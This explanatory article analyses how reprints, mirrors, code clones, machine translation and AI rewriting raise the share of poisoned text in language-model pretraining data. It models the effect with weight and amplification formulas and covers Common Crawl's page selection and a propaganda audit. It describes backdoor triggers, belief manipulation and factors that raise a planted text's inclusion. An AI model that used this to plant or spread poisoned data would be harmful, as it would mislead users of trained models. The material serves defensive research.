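# How Syndication and Mirroring Multiply Poisoned Text in Language Model Training Data

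## What weight in training data means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from text that other people have put on the web. Data poisoning exploits this by planting text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the finished model behaves in a way the developer did not choose. Web text also spreads as newspapers reprint agency stories, mirror sites reproduce other sites page by page, and translators and paraphrasing software produce further versions. Each page that carries a text is another chance for it to enter the training data, and if several get through, the model trains on much the same text several times. How much the repetition adds to the text's influence depends on how developers process the pages before training.

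### From web page to training run

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is the smallest unit of text the model handles, and can be a single character, a piece of a word or something longer (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody marks sentences as true or false, so training on a sentence makes the model more likely to predict it whether or not it is true, and whoever wrote it.

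Training a language model takes trillions of tokens, far more than people could write to order or check by hand, so developers turn to the web. They often use Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and releases them for free in dated snapshots. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% used some filtered version of Common Crawl. The archive holds only a small part of the web. Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hate speech and other unpleasant material so that researchers can study it, and whoever builds a corpus from the archive has to do the cleaning.

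*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes that cleaning in unusual detail. The Olmo developers took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from each page's code, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut these to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the rest by topic and quality, and the developers sampled from them, favouring the better pages, to make a final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of that mix, from 3.15 billion documents. About one in eighty of the original documents therefore reached training, though many of the removed documents were copies of text that remained.

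The order of the steps can differ. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a newer corpus built from the same archive, in which exact duplicates are removed early, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion before the blocklist for spam and adult domains is applied. The order changes what a text gains from being copied.

Outsiders can try to poison pre-training data because its raw material is public. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or fill a website with whatever they like. Later training stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant, use smaller collections that people often curate and verify, and poisoning them takes access that ordinary web users lack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also draws this contrast. But an outsider who publishes a page has little direct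 control over whether a crawler stores it, the extraction software keeps the relevant passage, or the filters let it through.

### Backdoors, beliefs and intent

Poisoned text is text in training data that pushes a model towards behaviour or beliefs that someone outside the developer wants. There are two kinds, and copying affects them differently.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote normally until it encountered a short trigger string, then produced gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to type it.

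Belief manipulation shifts what the model says about a subject for anyone who asks, without needing a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested it with product preferences (HP printers over Epson ones) and with factual errors, such as California being larger than Texas. They counted the attack as a success when the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side than to one favouring the other.

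An editor might well reprint a slanted but readable article, but is very unlikely to reprint a page of gibberish with an odd string in the middle. An automated mirror would copy the gibberish too. Syndication, meaning republication by other outlets, therefore matters mostly for belief manipulation, while mirroring can multiply either kind of poisoned text.

Whoever writes such an article may not have a language model in mind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese state scripts or curates and that newspapers and websites then repeat. This news is meant for human readers, but it also ends up in training data. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to poisoning, "although it does not necessarily require intent". Weight is calculated the same way for a planted article, a press release and a sincere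 editorial, regardless of intent.

### The weight formula

Call any page that carries the text a version, whether it has the text verbatim, trimmed, translated or reworded. Two numbers describe what happens to version *i*. The first, *p*, is the probability that the page ends up in the final corpus. The second, *u*, is the number of times training reads it if it does. The weight of the text is the sum over all *n* versions:

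W = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

One reading of one version is an exposure, so W is the expected number of exposures.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated *p* for text in public comment sections by simulating the process on stored pages, without posting anything to live sites. They multiplied three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. The product is about 0.13%, which shows how small *p* can be. For a comment already on a crawled page, only the last two probabilities apply, and their product is about 4%. The body of an article may do better, since extraction software is designed to keep main text and discard what surrounds it. However, the *p* in the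 formula also has to include the chance that a crawler stores the page in the first place, which this estimate omits because it used pages that had already been crawled.

As for *u*, Albalak and colleagues describe data selection as assigning each item a whole number, where zero drops it, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. This deliberate repetition is called upsampling. The Olmo developers let their best web pages appear up to seven times, and the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes upsampling as a way to increase the exposure of verified, high-value data. A reprint on a well-regarded site can therefore add several exposures, while the same text on a low-quality page can add none. Repeat captures of a page across snapshots also count towards *u* if duplicate removal leaves them in.

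The amplification factor compares W with what the original page would have achieved alone:

A = W / (p₀u₀)

Here p₀ and u₀ are the values the original page would have if no copies existed. This condition is needed because copies affect one another. Duplicate removal keeps one version and discards others, so a tenth reprint can lower the chances that the first nine are kept. The sum for W still holds, since expected values add up whether or not the events are linked, but the values of *p* in it change.

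The weight can be small even when the factor is large, because ten times a very small number is still small. The factor also has no finite value when p₀ is zero, meaning the original had no chance of being included on its own. Baack notes that the New York Times and Facebook block Common Crawl from most of their pages. If a blocked article reaches a Common Crawl corpus only through reprints, its p₀ is zero, though its weight may be modest. In such cases only W is worth quoting.

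### An original and nine reprints

Suppose an article has nine verbatim reprints, each of the ten pages has a 0.2 chance of getting past every obstacle other than duplicate removal, and each page that gets in is used once in training. The original alone would have a weight of 0.2. Without duplicate removal, the ten pages together have a weight of 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the amplification factor is 2 / 0.2 = 10.

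Suppose the developer now keeps one copy from each group of duplicates. Training can then use the article at most once, but the factor drops to 1, or close to it, only if duplicate removal comes first, while all ten pages are still present. In that case, one page remains with its 0.2 chance, and the reprints add nothing.

If the other losses come first, the article gets in whenever at least one of the ten pages survives them. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten pages are lost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the chance that at least one survives is about 0.893. A single page has a 0.2 chance, so the reprints make the article about 4.46 times as likely to get in, even though the model never trains on more than one copy.

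Real pipelines tend to lose pages both before and after the comparison. Let *a* be a page's chance of surviving up to duplicate removal and *b* the kept copy's chance of surviving what follows. For *n* copies the weight is b × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ). The original's weight alone is a × b, so *b* cancels:

A = (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

| When the developer removes duplicates | Expected exposures | Amplification factor |
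|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 10 |
| After all other losses (a = 0.2, b = 1) | 0.89 | 4.46 |
| Partway (a = 0.4, b = 0.5) | 0.50 | 2.48 |
| Before all other losses (a = 1, b = 0.2) | 0.20 | 1 |

The factor cannot exceed 1/a, however many reprints there are. In the table's second row, this limit is 5. The last row is an idealisation because a developer can compare only pages that a crawler has stored, and one of the losses is that some pages are never stored. The Olmo pipeline fits the partway case because it applies rule-based filters before removing duplicates and selects for quality afterwards.

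If only one page in a hundred survives to the duplicate comparison, ten copies give a factor of about 9.6, close to the 10 they would give with no duplicate removal. Two copies rarely both reach the comparison, so there is seldom a duplicate to remove.

The weak assumption here is that each page is kept or lost independently of the others. Ten pages with the same wording will tend to pass or fail a language or quality filter together, and if all ten were always kept or lost together, the factor under duplicate removal would again be 1. In this example, where all the losses come before duplicate removal, the true factor is between 1 and 4.46. The calculation also assumes that the developer's software recognises all ten pages as one group, which is a fair assumption for verbatim reprints but a poor one for translations.

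### From exposures to an effective dose

Counting exposures treats a loose paraphrase as equal to the original. To correct for that, give each version a third number, *s*, for how much one reading of it counts compared with one reading of an exact copy:

D = p₁u₁s₁ + p₂u₂s₂ + … + pₙuₙsₙ

D is the effective dose, in units of exact copies. If the nine reprints above had been rewrites with *s* = 0.5, and nobody had removed any of them, the effective dose would be 0.2 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 2 for verbatim copies.

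The best measurements of *s* so far concern memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies of a 100-token passage into books, trained a model further on those books, and tested how well they could tell inserted passages from unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced. A single copy gave 0.59. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) puts the effect of copies with a tenth of their text changed at 60–80% of an exact copy's, which would make *s* about 0.6 to 0.8.

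That range may not be constant. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable, so *s* depends on the model as well as the text. A rewording that does little to help a model remember a passage might also do a good deal to make it favour the passage's claims. The definition allows *s* to exceed 1. The sum also assumes that a tenth exposure adds as much as the first, a simplification that experiments could overturn.

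### Two ways to state a dose

Researchers report the amount of poison in training data either as a number of documents or as a share of all tokens. Zhang and colleagues used shares, with a main setting of 0.1%, or a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. Souly and colleagues used counts but also gave the equivalent shares. Their 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for their model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.00016% for their model with 13 billion, which was trained on far more clean text.

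The two measures differ greatly at the scale of a full corpus. The same 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo mix. Reaching a share of 0.1% would take about 3.5 million documents of that length.

A count of documents also doesn't show how much of each one is poison. The simulated comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average document in the Olmo web pool has about 840 tokens. A page of that length with one such comment counts as one poisoned document, though only about 6% of its tokens are poison. Nor does a count distinguish different documents from copies of the same one. The 250 documents in the Souly experiments shared a trigger, but each combined a random excerpt of ordinary text with its own random gibberish, while 250 reprints of an article all repeat the same text.

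If the copies are equal in length, an amplification factor of 4 multiplies the number of poisoned documents by four. It also multiplies their share of the corpus by nearly four, because they make up so little of it. But if a developer doubles the clean text without adding poisoned documents, the dose by count stays the same while the dose by share falls by half.

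## How one text becomes many web pages

People and software create most versions of a text before any crawler arrives. Some versions repeat the original word for word at another web address, while others keep only a paragraph or just the facts. The amount of original wording a version keeps affects both duplicate removal and the effective dose of poisoned text.

### News agency copy

A news agency, or wire service, such as the Associated Press sells its reports to newspapers and websites, which may publish them unchanged. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Newswire*, transcribed 138 million front-page articles from scans of American local newspapers published from 1878 to 1977 and grouped those that came from the same dispatch. They found 2.7 million distinct wire articles, which appeared 32.1 million times, or about 12 times each on average. Articles on popular subjects appeared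 more often, and those that mention Dwight Eisenhower averaged 33.7 appearances.

The average of 12 is biased upward because the count excludes articles with three or fewer reproductions, most of which were repeat scans of a single newspaper. The count also misses reprints on inside pages and in papers that nobody has digitised, which biases the average downward.

An earlier study by the same group has no such cut-off. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues had annotators read every front-page article in a large set of newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974 and match the copies by hand. The four days yielded 19,199 printed articles, which came from 11,891 distinct ones. Only 1,683 of these, or 14%, appeared more than once, and they averaged 5.3 appearances. (The paper gives 6.3, which fits only the 1955 sample.) The average across all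 distinct articles was 1.6 appearances.

This difference matters a lot when estimating amplification. A reprint count of 5 or 12 describes texts that editors had already chosen to reprint, and a planted article has to be chosen first.

The averages also hide how unequal the group sizes were. A group of *n* copies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the annotators' total of 83,543 matching pairs implies that a reprint picked at random belonged to a group of about 20. A few dispatches ran nearly everywhere, and most of the others ran in a handful of papers.

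Local papers wrote their own headlines, so the original headlines rarely survived. Agency bureaus edited the stories before passing them on, and newspapers cut them to fit the space. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of word sequences two documents share divided by the number found in either. If a newspaper prints only the first half of a dispatch, verbatim, its similarity to the full dispatch is about 0.5. Using three-word sequences, Silcock and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.30 between copies of the same article, and 19% of the pairs had no run of ten words in common. Much of the difference comes from scanning errors, which break up word sequences even where no editor changed the text. Copies that were digital from the start should score higher.

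### Copying between news sites

The most detailed evidence for the web comes from France and is now rather old. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything that the main French news media published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. They sorted the news coverage into 25,000 stories and searched each article for passages that had already appeared elsewhere. Only 32.6% of the content was original. By volume, this is equivalent to every original piece appearing about three times, once from its producer and twice from outlets that copied it.

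However, few outlets pasted in whole articles. An article that copied from another reproduced 9.4% of it on average. Agency material spread more widely, with six outlets on average using the same content. The software caught only verbatim passages, so the true extent of borrowing was greater. In a quarter of cases, a story reached another outlet's site in under four minutes, which leaves little time for checking. Apart from agency copy, only 3.4% of documents credited the competitor they had copied.

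The French figures are evidence of many partial versions of an article and far fewer full ones. Counting a page that carries a tenth of the article as a full exposure would overstate the dose of poisoned text.

The count is lower for American online news. Silcock and colleagues ran their matching software on RealNews, a collection of around 13 million news articles from one filtered Common Crawl snapshot, and found about 324,000 groups of near-duplicates, averaging 2.8 articles each. They attribute some of these to news aggregators, which make small edits to a story before posting it on their own sites. The figure includes only copies that were in the snapshot and passed the filters, so it understates how often sites republish stories. But in a sample of 50 groups that a standard text-matching method had missed, a fifth were false matches, often because one article was an updated report of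 the same event.

### Press releases

Companies and campaigns can pay a distribution service to send out a press release. The service passes it to newsrooms and to partner websites, some of which post releases automatically. The client supplies both the headline and the body, so partner sites usually keep both, along with the standard closing paragraph about the company. They add menus and perhaps a notice that the text is paid for. A journalist who works from the release will change much more.

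The French study does not separate press releases from other text, and its method would treat the second site to post a release as having copied the first. Distributors give clients lists of the pages that carried a release, but those lists are partly marketing, and a copy on a page that no crawler visits does not add to the text's share of the training data.

### Scrapers, mirrors and Wikipedia

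A text can spread without anyone selling or sending it. A scraper site copies articles from other sites, usually to earn advertising revenue or to look like a working publication. A mirror copies an entire site. In both cases, the menus, advertisements and web address change, but the main text stays the same apart from small substitutions, such as the name of the publication.

Wikipedia is an obvious target for copying because its licence lets anyone reuse the text if they credit it. In *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (2018), Alshomary, Völske and colleagues compared all 4.2 million English articles with a 10% sample of Common Crawl, which held 591 million pages. They found 1.6 million cases of reuse on 4,898 websites. Nearly all the sites carried advertisements, and 94% of the pages with copied text never mentioned Wikipedia. In nearly every case, the copied text made up more than 90% of the page's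 main content.

But these 1.6 million cases come from only about 15,000 pages, or more than 100 per page, probably because many Wikipedia articles share a template. Articles on Polish villages, for instance, differ in little except the names and distances, so a page that copies one of them will match many. The number of pages is therefore a better measure of copying than the number of cases. Scaling up tenfold to the full crawl gives about 150,000 copying pages for 4.2 million articles, so the average article would have far less than one copy in the archive. The search missed some reuse (its first stage recovered about two thirds of the known cases in a test), but correcting for that would still leave the average far below one.

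This sample also shows little sign of complete mirrors. The copying sites averaged about three such pages each, and the largest, the wiki host wikia.com, had 563. Either most of these sites copied single articles, or the archive had stored only a few pages from the larger mirrors. Well-known articles probably have many more copies than obscure ones, though the study does not break its counts down that way.

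An error can also remain in copies after the original is corrected. When Wikipedia's editors remove a false claim, a site that copied the article earlier keeps the claim until its owner updates the page. Alshomary and colleagues describe the same problem inside Wikipedia, where passages copied from one article to another come to differ as people edit them separately.

### Code repositories

Language models also train on program code, much of it from GitHub, a site where developers store projects. Programmers often copy a library of functions into their own project, including its comments. Lopes and colleagues (2017) mapped the resulting duplicates in *DéjàVu*, which covered 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects. According to the summary in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files.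 If that means 70% of the files were clones, each distinct file had an average of 3.3 copies, including the original.

As with newspapers, most files have no copies and a few have a great many. *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) found that 86% of roughly 3.9 million Java files had no exact clone. The rest were mostly general-purpose utilities or parts of common libraries, which developers had copied as whole directories. The copies kept their file names in 99.7% of cases. The study covered only Java and counted only exact matches, so the two results need not conflict. In either case, a passage in a popular library is copied along with the library, which makes it much more likely to spread than the same passage in an ordinary project.

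Repositories also multiply text by keeping every past version of each file. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, studied an archive of 50 million software projects and described a "combinatorial explosion" of identical files across commits, the saved steps in a project's history. Near-identical files add to the duplication. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 randomly chosen active repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. The median was 89 among 25 mature projects. Each edit changes only a few lines, so about nine tokens in ten of a changed file already existed before the change.

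These history counts matter only if a developer trains on full past versions. Older code collections took just the latest version of each repository, but newer ones increasingly include the history. Chopra reports that bug fixes from 12 well-known projects were still present in a median of 18 later versions of the files they changed. Other added lines would persist similarly unless somebody noticed and removed them.

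### Machine translation

A translation keeps little of the original wording except names and numbers, but it can convey the whole message. Cheap translation software has made translation a common way for web text to multiply. Propagandists use it too, including those behind the Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated the scale of translation on the web from Common Crawl snapshots of December 2017 to February 2020. They took sentence pairs that an earlier project had matched across languages and combined them into groups of sentences that are all translations of one another. In the snapshots, 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one translation. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. The average group spanned 2.9 languages,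 but most groups (62.5%) spanned only two, and 3.2% spanned eight or more.

The study found that 57.1% of translated sentences belong to groups of three or more languages. This figure excludes sentences without a translation, which include most of those in English and French. In languages with little text online, though, translations make up a large part of all the text. The ten languages with the least data averaged 8.6 languages per group, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Because these languages have so little text, each translated text is also a larger share of a model's training data in that language.

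The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect but fairly strong. Translations were worse for sentences that appeared in more languages, with estimated quality falling from 74.5 points for two languages to 68.3 for eight or more. The most widely translated material was also rather poor before translation. Opinion and conversation made up 22.5% of the English sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages, and most of the ones the researchers traced came from low-effort articles such as tips for new boat owners. The share of news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. This kind of mass translation seems to be driven by advertising revenue, so a political article would not necessarily be translated as widely.

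The method works on sentences, so it cannot show how many whole pages have translations. Short stock phrases may match even when nobody translated one page from the other. Common Crawl also finds new pages by following links, and sites often link to their own translations, which could inflate the counts. On the other hand, the snapshots predate the spread of chatbots, which can translate and rewrite an article in one step.

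### Rewriting with language models

DC Weekly, a propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, made exactly that change. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded its full archive before the operation became public. Their paper, *Generative propaganda* (2025), uses 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 to compare what the site published before and after 20 September.

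Before that date, DC Weekly copied stories word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced mentions of the source with its own name. Afterwards, searches for snippets of its articles didn't find the same wording elsewhere, but the facts, people, quotations and pictures still matched stories on other sites from the same day. Some articles also included stray remarks from the software, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the model that had generated the text.

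The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. But they studied only one site, with no comparison group, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time. The operators also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to choose which to run, so faster rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

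The site also widened its range of sources and subjects. It began to draw on Fox News and on Russian state media, which the software translated into English. A topic model, which estimates the mixture of subjects in each article, gave an average diversity score of 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after. This score doesn't directly measure how many subjects the site covered. A separate classifier found much more about guns and crime after the switch, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

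The rewriting had removed the shared wording. In a survey of 880 Americans, the rewritten articles on Ukraine were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

None of this shows that any one story gained more copies. DC Weekly published more stories, each apparently once. More copies would come from several sites rewriting the same story, and the operation did go on to set up similar pages under the names of other American cities. The rewriting also changed the message. Leaked instructions asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and the American government, so an ordinary Fox News report could come out as propaganda. Here AI turned other people's articles into poisoned text, which is different from multiplying a poisoned text that already existed. (Model developers rewrite web text too, but they do it after crawling.)

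### Quotations

Sometimes outlets copy only a sentence or two of a text, as a quotation. Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*, collected 618,328 quotations from 123,396 articles published in European and Russian media between May 2018 and October 2019. Their software matched 367,000 of these quotations to at least one other. The median quotation appeared in three outlets. At the high end, 57 outlets used an American statement about Turkey's purchase of Russian air defence systems. About 22% of the software's matches were wrong.

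Two outlets may share a quotation because both sent reporters to the same press conference. To separate influence from coincidence, the researchers modelled which outlets usually follow which, and estimated what each would have published if the earlier outlet had not used the quotation. On average, they attribute 24.2% of other Russian outlets' later use of a quotation to the state-controlled outlet that used it first. The estimate for Radio Echo Moscow, a station known for its independence, was 24.7%. These figures depend on the model capturing the other reasons outlets resemble one another.

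The words around a quotation can reverse its effect. When RT's Russian service quoted the American secretary of state accusing Russia of breaking a missile treaty, it followed the quotation with the Kremlin's claim that the United States had broken the treaty. A count of matching quotations would treat this page as spreading the American message, but a language model trained on the page would be trained on the accusation and the rebuttal together.

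### The routes compared

The counts below come from different decades and use different units. Except for the Wikipedia and repository history counts, they either cover only texts that somebody had already copied or are averages that a few heavily copied texts raise.

| Route | What changes | Typical number of copies | Wording that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency stories in American newspapers, 1878–1977 | Headline, length, light edits | 5 to 12 appearances if reprinted; 1.6 across all front-page articles | Average Jaccard similarity of 0.30, lowered by scanning errors |
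| French news sites, 2013 | Passages move into new articles | 6 outlets for agency material | Verbatim passages, on average 9.4% of the copied article |
| Press releases | Menus and notices around the text | Not counted separately | Nearly all when posted automatically |
| Copies of Wikipedia, 2018 | Site design, advertisements, missing credit | Far less than 1 per article in the crawl | Most of the copied passage |
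| Code files on GitHub | Usually nothing | About 3 per distinct file, but none for most Java files | All, for exact clones |
| Versions in a code repository's history | A few lines per edit | Equivalent of 19 copies, or 89 in mature projects | About nine tokens in ten from one version to the next |
| Machine translation, 2017–2020 | Language | 2.9 languages per translated sentence, including the original | Little beyond names and numbers |
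| AI rewriting at DC Weekly, 2023 | Wording, tone, sometimes language | Apparently 1 per source story | Quotations and names |
| Quotations in European and Russian media | Everything around the quotation | 3 outlets, and up to 57 | Most of the quotation |

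## Which copies a crawler stores, and how often

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. The largest AI developers run their own crawlers and publish little about how those crawlers choose pages. Common Crawl is much better documented, partly because its engineers study their own archive. The archive is an imperfect record of the web, partly because it holds only a sample of pages and includes some of them repeatedly. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

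### How Common Crawl picks pages

Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack. New addresses come from earlier crawls, from a small exploratory crawl just before each main one, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. The database drops an address if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. Each main crawl fetches two to three billion pages, about a tenth of the 25 billion.

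Links largely determine which tenth. Common Crawl scores every domain (a site's registered name, such as example.com) by its harmonic centrality, which is high when many other domains link to it directly or at a few removes:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other domains u

Here d(v,u) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *u* to domain *v*. Ten domains that link directly to a site add 10 to its score, and a hundred more that are two links away add 100 × ½ = 50. PageRank, the measure associated with Google, instead gives more weight to links from important pages. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to inflate with artificial links.

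A domain's score limits how many of its pages can enter the database and how many can enter each crawl, and affects which pages are chosen. The crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel listed the selection steps in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, on Common Crawl's mailing list. The software starts with a page's score and adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, or more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last saw the address, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged. It then drops addresses below a threshold and takes the highest-scoring ones from each domain until it reaches the domain's limit.

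As a result, the crawler stores only part of almost every site. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample that generally holds a random subset of a site's pages. Even Wikipedia is incomplete. A reprint on a well-linked newspaper's site is therefore much more likely to be stored than the same text on an obscure blog, and the number of pages stored from a mirror of a large site depends on the links to the mirror itself. This may help explain why so few pages from Wikipedia mirrors turned up in the Common Crawl sample described earlier.

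Site owners also have some control over what the crawler stores. It obeys robots.txt, a file that owners can use to point it to a sitemap or to exclude it, as many publishers now do. Some owners block it without knowing. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of sites, blocks AI crawlers by default on domains created there after July 2025. That default would apply to new scraper sites as well as new newspapers.

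Common Crawl may also never archive a translation that shares an address with its English original, because its machines are in the United States and a page available in several languages may send them the English version. English made up about 41% of a recent crawl, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026).

### Repeat captures

Most pages a crawler fetches come from addresses it has visited before. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that crawl's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses Common Crawl had never visited, so about two thirds were revisits. The share was about 77% in June, calculated from the counts in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). Baack's figure for 2023 was around half.

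Nagel told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that only about 0.5% of captures duplicated an address in the same crawl, which happens because two addresses can redirect to the same page. Repeats build up across crawls instead. A small number of high-scoring addresses are captured in every crawl or almost every crawl. But the crawler also estimates how quickly each page changes and returns less and less often to those that stay the same, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in July. A news article seldom changes after its first few days, so most copies of one probably get only a few captures.

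Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano give a formula for the average. They treat the web as a pool of addresses, some of which disappear between crawls while new ones replace them. If an address survives from one crawl to the next with probability α, and each crawl fetches a share *c* of the pool, the expected number of captures over its life is:

c × α / (1 − α)

The best page-level values come from a much narrower archive. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) studied 15 crawls of German university websites, made roughly every six months. They estimated that each crawl reached 46% of the pages it could have reached, and that 73% of addresses survived a year, or about 85% per half-year. With these values, the formula gives about 2.7 captures per address.

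Common Crawl's own average could be higher or lower, since it crawls more often but covers a far larger pool much more thinly. The formula also assumes that every page has the same chance, which is not true under the scoring system. When Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano fitted a more flexible model to Common Crawl, they found that about 40% of the domains in the pool behaved as a permanent core, present in every crawl, while the rest appeared only in some. They estimated that each crawl covers about 78% of domains, but a domain counts as covered if the crawler stores a single page from it.

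In FineWeb, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, duplicate removal often leaves these repeat captures in.

### Propaganda in the archive

The most direct evidence of which propaganda reaches Common Crawl comes from *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for material from three Russian sources and one Chinese network.

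The largest of these is the Pravda network, whose sites republish posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The archive held 37 pages from its English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap gives crawlers a full list of its articles, but the sitemap had been growing since 2023, so it does not explain the timing of the jump. DFRLab thinks the domain had probably become more valuable to the crawler. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that English-language sites across the media link to Pravda pages. This would fit DFRLab's explanation, since such links raise a domain's centrality, but nobody has checked whether they caused the jump.

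Forty thousand pages is a thousandfold increase but still small compared with the size of a crawl. The November 2025 crawl contained 2.29 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), so even if all 40,000 had been in it, they would have made up about one page in 57,000. The archive also holds only part of what the network publishes. DFRLab found that the English site's sitemap was growing much faster than the number of archived pages. By November 2026 the whole network had published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026).

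The much larger count in Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* is a poor guide to the Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl. Brandizzi counted nearly two million non-English documents from 306 Pravda-related domains in the 2024 data. But two thirds of the documents in the full count, which goes back to 2013, were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia have Pravda ("truth") in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

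DFRLab also looked for a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and found at least 17 captures from 2023. Revisits to one address should produce fewer, because Common Crawl releases at most about one main crawl a month and schedules each address once per crawl. Some of the 17 presumably came from other addresses that carried the article, from redirects or from Common Crawl's separate news crawl, so the count probably mixes repeat captures with copies.

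The way a site is built can keep its text out of Common Crawl's archive, as the Chinese case shows. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites pass off state media stories as independent news. Their pages load the article with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser after the page arrives. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page as it arrives and never runs the code. DFRLab checked several stored Glassbridge pages and found no article text in any of them. The same domains also carry paid press releases, which do not depend on JavaScript, and the archive had stored these in full.

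### Completion tests on Llama 3.1

To test whether archived text had reached a model, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
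|---|---|---|
| RT article on biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost verbatim |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No matching text |
| Glassbridge articles | Empty shells | No matching text |
| Glassbridge press releases | Full text | A release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, almost verbatim, and firms' contact details |
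| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, roughly 40,000 a year later | Not testable, since most pages postdate the training data |

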